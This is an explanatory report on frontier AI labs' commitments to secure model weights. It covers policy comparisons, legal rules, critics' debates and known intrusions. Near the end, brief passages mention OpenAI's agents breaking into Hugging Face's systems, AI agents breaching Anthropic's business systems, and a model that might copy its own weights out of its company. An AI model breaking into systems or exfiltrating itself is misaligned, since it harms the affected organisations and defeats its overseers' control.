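OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which it introduced in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. The rewritten version has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones.

A High model needs security controls that meet a High standard. OpenAI defined that standard as a list of good practices, including several layers of defence, tight limits on access, checks on suppliers and regular outside audits. It did not tie the standard to a RAND level or name the attackers the controls should stop, which makes it hard to show that OpenAI has failed to meet it. In July 2025 the company began treating its product ChatGPT agent as High for biology.

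OpenAI's April 2025 text did not define a security standard for Critical models, but OpenAI promised to halt development of any such model until it had defined one. This is stricter than anything left in Anthropic's policy. However, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

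In a June 2024 account of its research systems, OpenAI said that several people had to approve access to sensitive weights, and that data could leave only for destinations on an approved list. An intruder who takes over an approved destination can get around that restriction, so it works best combined with a limit on how fast data leaves, like Anthropic's. OpenAI's essay on secure infrastructure, published a month earlier, called for chips that would keep weights encrypted until they reached an authorised processor. OpenAI presented this as a proposal for the industry to work on and did not promise to have such chips by any date.

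### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the month Flynn arrived. Since February 2025 it has named a RAND security level (SL) for each danger threshold. In the September 2025 version it recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommended SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can automate it.

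Google DeepMind thus asked for less security than Anthropic did around a model that helps make weapons, since Anthropic's ASL-3 covers criminal gangs and corporate spies, whom RAND places at SL3. Both companies call for SL4 for models that can automate AI research. A thief could use such a model to build better ones, so the loss would grow over time.

These levels are minimum recommendations for the whole field and do not show how well Google protects Gemini. Google DeepMind also warned that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later, which drew more publicity because Anthropic had originally promised more.

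| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Attacker to be stopped | Most attackers, excluding states that target it | Not specified | From opportunistic professionals (SL2) to standard state operations (SL4) |
| Trigger | Model could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Model reaches High in any of three areas | Model reaches a danger threshold |
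| Binding? | A promise to maintain ASL-3; SL4 is only a recommendation | A promise, adjustable if a rival is less careful | A recommendation that may depend on others |
| Outside check | Yearly review of procedures; review of some Risk Reports | Regular security audits | No regular audit promised |

All three companies revise these documents often, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have changed theirs since 2025. A later OpenAI version could, for example, define the Critical standard.

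### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer, whether by outsiders or its own people. The law sets no minimum level of security. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically break the law.

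The European Union's AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the machines they run on. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least non-state outsiders and insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes the insiders with the most access, though the company may cover them in its legal documents. The Code also expects measures such as encryption, a register of the devices that hold weights, and independent security reviews. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026.

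The two regimes differ most on when a company must report a theft. In California, a company must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident if the theft leads to death or injury. Signatories of the European Code must report a serious breach within five days of discovering it, even if nobody has been hurt.

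## Do outsiders think the companies keep their security promises?

Critics have accused Anthropic of breaking one security promise, and several think all three companies promise too little. These critics rely on published policies, product announcements and public statements by staff, and none has inspected the defences. Their judgments therefore depend heavily on how the policies are worded.

### Can cloud companies reach Claude's weights?

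The most specific accusation came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who work on AI risk. He published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* there in November 2025, having sent Anthropic much the same text a month or two earlier. His argument had five steps:

1. Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against a list of attackers that included "corporate espionage teams".
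2. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds and had just announced that it would use Microsoft's too. Claude is available in so many regions that copies of the weights must sit in a large number of ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order its own spies to take the weights, and could clear their way to the machines by altering access logs or redirecting a new copy of Claude to a different machine.
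4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could get the weights out of a running machine. Anthropic had published a paper on how to prevent this, and most of the measures in it were not yet standard practice.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably violating its own policy.

Habryka didn't expect this to happen soon. He thought it about 50 per cent likely that at least one of the three cloud companies had a capable team, and about 6 per cent likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He complained that Anthropic had named the attackers it would withstand without making an exception for those who probably wouldn't try, but he didn't call its choice reckless.

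Clinton, by then deputy CISO, created an account on the forum to reply. He wrote that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it runs its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that a cloud company could not extract the weights even with an executive's backing. Clinton replied briefly that a policy change on 14 May 2025 addressed the concern.

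That change added the standard's exclusion for "sophisticated insiders", Anthropic's term for insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Clinton's two answers are compatible, but he concedes more in the two together than the first suggests. A data centre can have every ASL-3 protection and still be open to its owner's executives if the standard doesn't cover them.

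Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who later led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, said the threat was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve a theft until AI was far more capable. At Claude's level of ability, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough.

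### Who counts as an insider?

Anthropic's defence works only if a cloud company's executives count as insiders. Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic, and said everyone he had asked did too. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky thought the broader reading was natural, and cited a definition from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

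Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking of people authorised to use the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to the systems that process them. This weakened his case. Under the policy's wording, a data centre manager with access to those systems may be a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic has promised nothing about such people. But under Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic has to be able to stop a manager who isn't authorised to use the weights. He guessed that such managers would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he was not confident of that. The two men did not reach agreement.

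The policy's wording mostly supports Habryka. The policy covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for companies that host Claude. Its list of attackers includes "internal employees", so the later distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders seems to be about Anthropic's own staff. It also requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would be odd wording if the partner counted as an insider. In Anthropic's favour, the definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access and doesn't mention employment. Habryka conceded that the broad reading was "not wholly inconsistent". Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

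Anthropic may have had a better defence, because the policy excludes about ten well-resourced non-state groups that can use zero-days. Habryka rejected this because the theft he imagined needs no zero-day, and because he thought the list would grow well past ten if it included companies like Amazon and Google. But the policy defines these groups by their ability, whether or not they use a zero-day in a given theft. Google employs a well-known team to find zero-days, so it is plausibly one of these groups.

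Reading the policy can't establish whether the theft would work. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Clinton had recommended in 2024. The security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in it that would undermine Amazon's claim that its staff can't get at customers' data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. Nitro is good evidence that a rogue administrator would fail, but weaker evidence that a team able to take a machine apart would fail, and it protects only Amazon's data centres. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's were easier to break into, though he said he was "really not confident" about this.

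Anthropic therefore seems to have promised more than its staff meant to, but Habryka has not shown that Anthropic's defences fall short of the promise. The dispute still matters because version 3.0 commits Anthropic to keeping its ASL-3 protections.

### Are the promises strong enough?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, thinks the companies would be badly protected even if they kept every promise. Before Anthropic adopted version 3.0, he wrote that all three planned for only about SL3 or SL4, even for models that could greatly speed up AI research. He called this "very inadequate" because a developer whose model can be stolen immediately can't spend much time on safety without being overtaken.

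He didn't think any company needed SL5 yet. But security specialists had given him the impression that building it would take at least a couple of years, so companies would have to start well before they needed it. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it would have isolated networks within one to two years, which fits that estimate. He also accepted that SL5 would slow a company down and that no company would adopt it alone.

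Stein-Perlman therefore asked companies to say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fell short of it. Anthropic did something similar in version 3.0, which separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but those recommendations stop at SL4. He had expected an honest answer to be SL5 by the time AI made a company's staff ten times faster.

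He thought OpenAI's standard for High models sounded like SL2 or slightly better, but was too vague to tell whether OpenAI met it. OpenAI promised to summarise its security findings in public, but he said the company had ignored similar promises before. He saw no reason to find Google DeepMind's plans credible, because they included no details and no way to hold the company to them.

Stein-Perlman also thought Anthropic had added the insider exclusion at the last minute because it couldn't meet the old standard. The timing fits, but he was guessing at the motive. He had a better technical objection, which was that hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its insiders can't stop many outsiders either. Anthropic still promises to stop a criminal gang that has hijacked an engineer's login, but the gang would have the same access as the insiders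 the standard excludes. Requiring a second person's approval helps, because the gang would also have to fool a colleague or hijack their account.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI judged version 3.0 more favorably than Stein-Perlman had judged its predecessor. They disliked it at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. The old commitment had also been weaker than it looked, since a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

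Williams and Freund were less happy about who checks the new promises. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They suggested that Anthropic could at least commit to minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals in its Roadmap. They also feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

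Anthropic delayed training in November 2026, which is some evidence against some outsiders' doubts that it would ever pause. But the delay was short and voluntary, so we can infer little from it about whether the company would accept a long and expensive one.

### What the safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4. In the July edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, each a C. Seven outside experts awarded the grades, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

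Very little of the grade concerns the security of weights. It comes up mainly under "risk treatment", one of four indicators in the section on safety frameworks, where the reviewers saw summaries of each company's policy. That section is one of six that are averaged to give the overall score. The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it.

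If a reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, risk treatment would make up one twenty-fourth of the total, or about 4 per cent, and the security of model weights would be only part of that. Moving from an F to an A on risk treatment would then raise a company's score by 0.17, less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a rough guide, because the reviewers chose their own weightings. A separate indicator also covers audits, including the security audits that OpenAI promises.

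The institute notes that Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework still assigns RAND security levels to dangerous models, but adopts only the goals and principles behind those levels, not the specific measures RAND lists. That makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Gemini has the protection the framework recommends.

The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. This might have made the grades harsher, but it is less likely to have affected the companies' ranking.

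### What intruders have reached

OpenAI and Anthropic have had at least three known security incidents in which someone reached, or allegedly tried to reach, internal information. There is no evidence that anyone took weights in any of them.

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and took details about its technology from a forum where staff discussed their work. Such details could help a thief work out a model's architecture. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to the New York Times report reprinted by The Star. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach that April. It did not announce the breach publicly, because no customer information had been stolen, and did not report it to the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

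While working at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. It said his security concerns were not the reason and disputed his description of its defences.

In the second case, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. A hidden microphone could pick up information that would help someone copy the weights, though it can't copy a file of several terabytes itself.

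The same month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached weights, source code or conversations (presumably users' chats with Claude). It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

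Anthropic's answer is reasonable about the weights, since a company should keep them well away from its payroll. But a spy could use salary records and internal messages to choose an employee to bribe or to write a convincing phishing email. The break-in also shows how much a company's security depends on its suppliers, as Habryka argued about cloud providers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so the incident mainly raises doubts about how well OpenAI controls its own models.

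### Why the absence of a known theft proves little

A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. A company with poor security is also less likely to have the records that would reveal a theft. An intelligence service could run the stolen model on its own computers for years and would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

A year without news of a theft is weak evidence that a company protects its weights well, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a well-defended company has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights each year, that a badly defended one has a 20 per cent chance, and that the public hears about one theft in four. The chance of a year without news is then 99.5 per cent for the well-defended company and 95 per cent for the badly defended one. Someone who began the year thinking a company equally likely to be well or badly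 defended should end it only 51 per cent confident that it is well defended.

Companies that do discover a breach may not announce it. The public learned of the OpenAI forum breach from a newspaper more than a year later, and Uber hid its breach for about as long. The reporting rules don't guarantee publicity. California requires a report of a theft only if someone is killed or injured, and reports under the European Code go to regulators, not the public.

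The lack of news about stolen weights is stronger evidence against public leaks than against secret theft. Llama's weights leaked onto the internet, where anyone could find them. If someone had leaked the weights of Claude, ChatGPT's models or Gemini in the same way, the public would almost certainly know.

### Will the new auditors check?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This carries out a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company is to set up controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor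 checks them independently, and a board committee oversees all of this work.

The companies also promised to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The auditors' job, as the White House has described it, does not include protecting weights from theft. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the auditors will "monitor model safety", and the controls it mentions concern models that access other systems in unexpected ways. That might cover a model that copied its own weights out of the company, but it would not obviously cover an engineer, a cloud executive or a foreign intelligence service that did the same.

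A company could also ask its auditor to examine weight security, and the accord's signatories are still working out their standards. For now, the regular security audits in OpenAI's framework come closest to such a check, since Anthropic's yearly outside review doesn't test whether the company's defences work.
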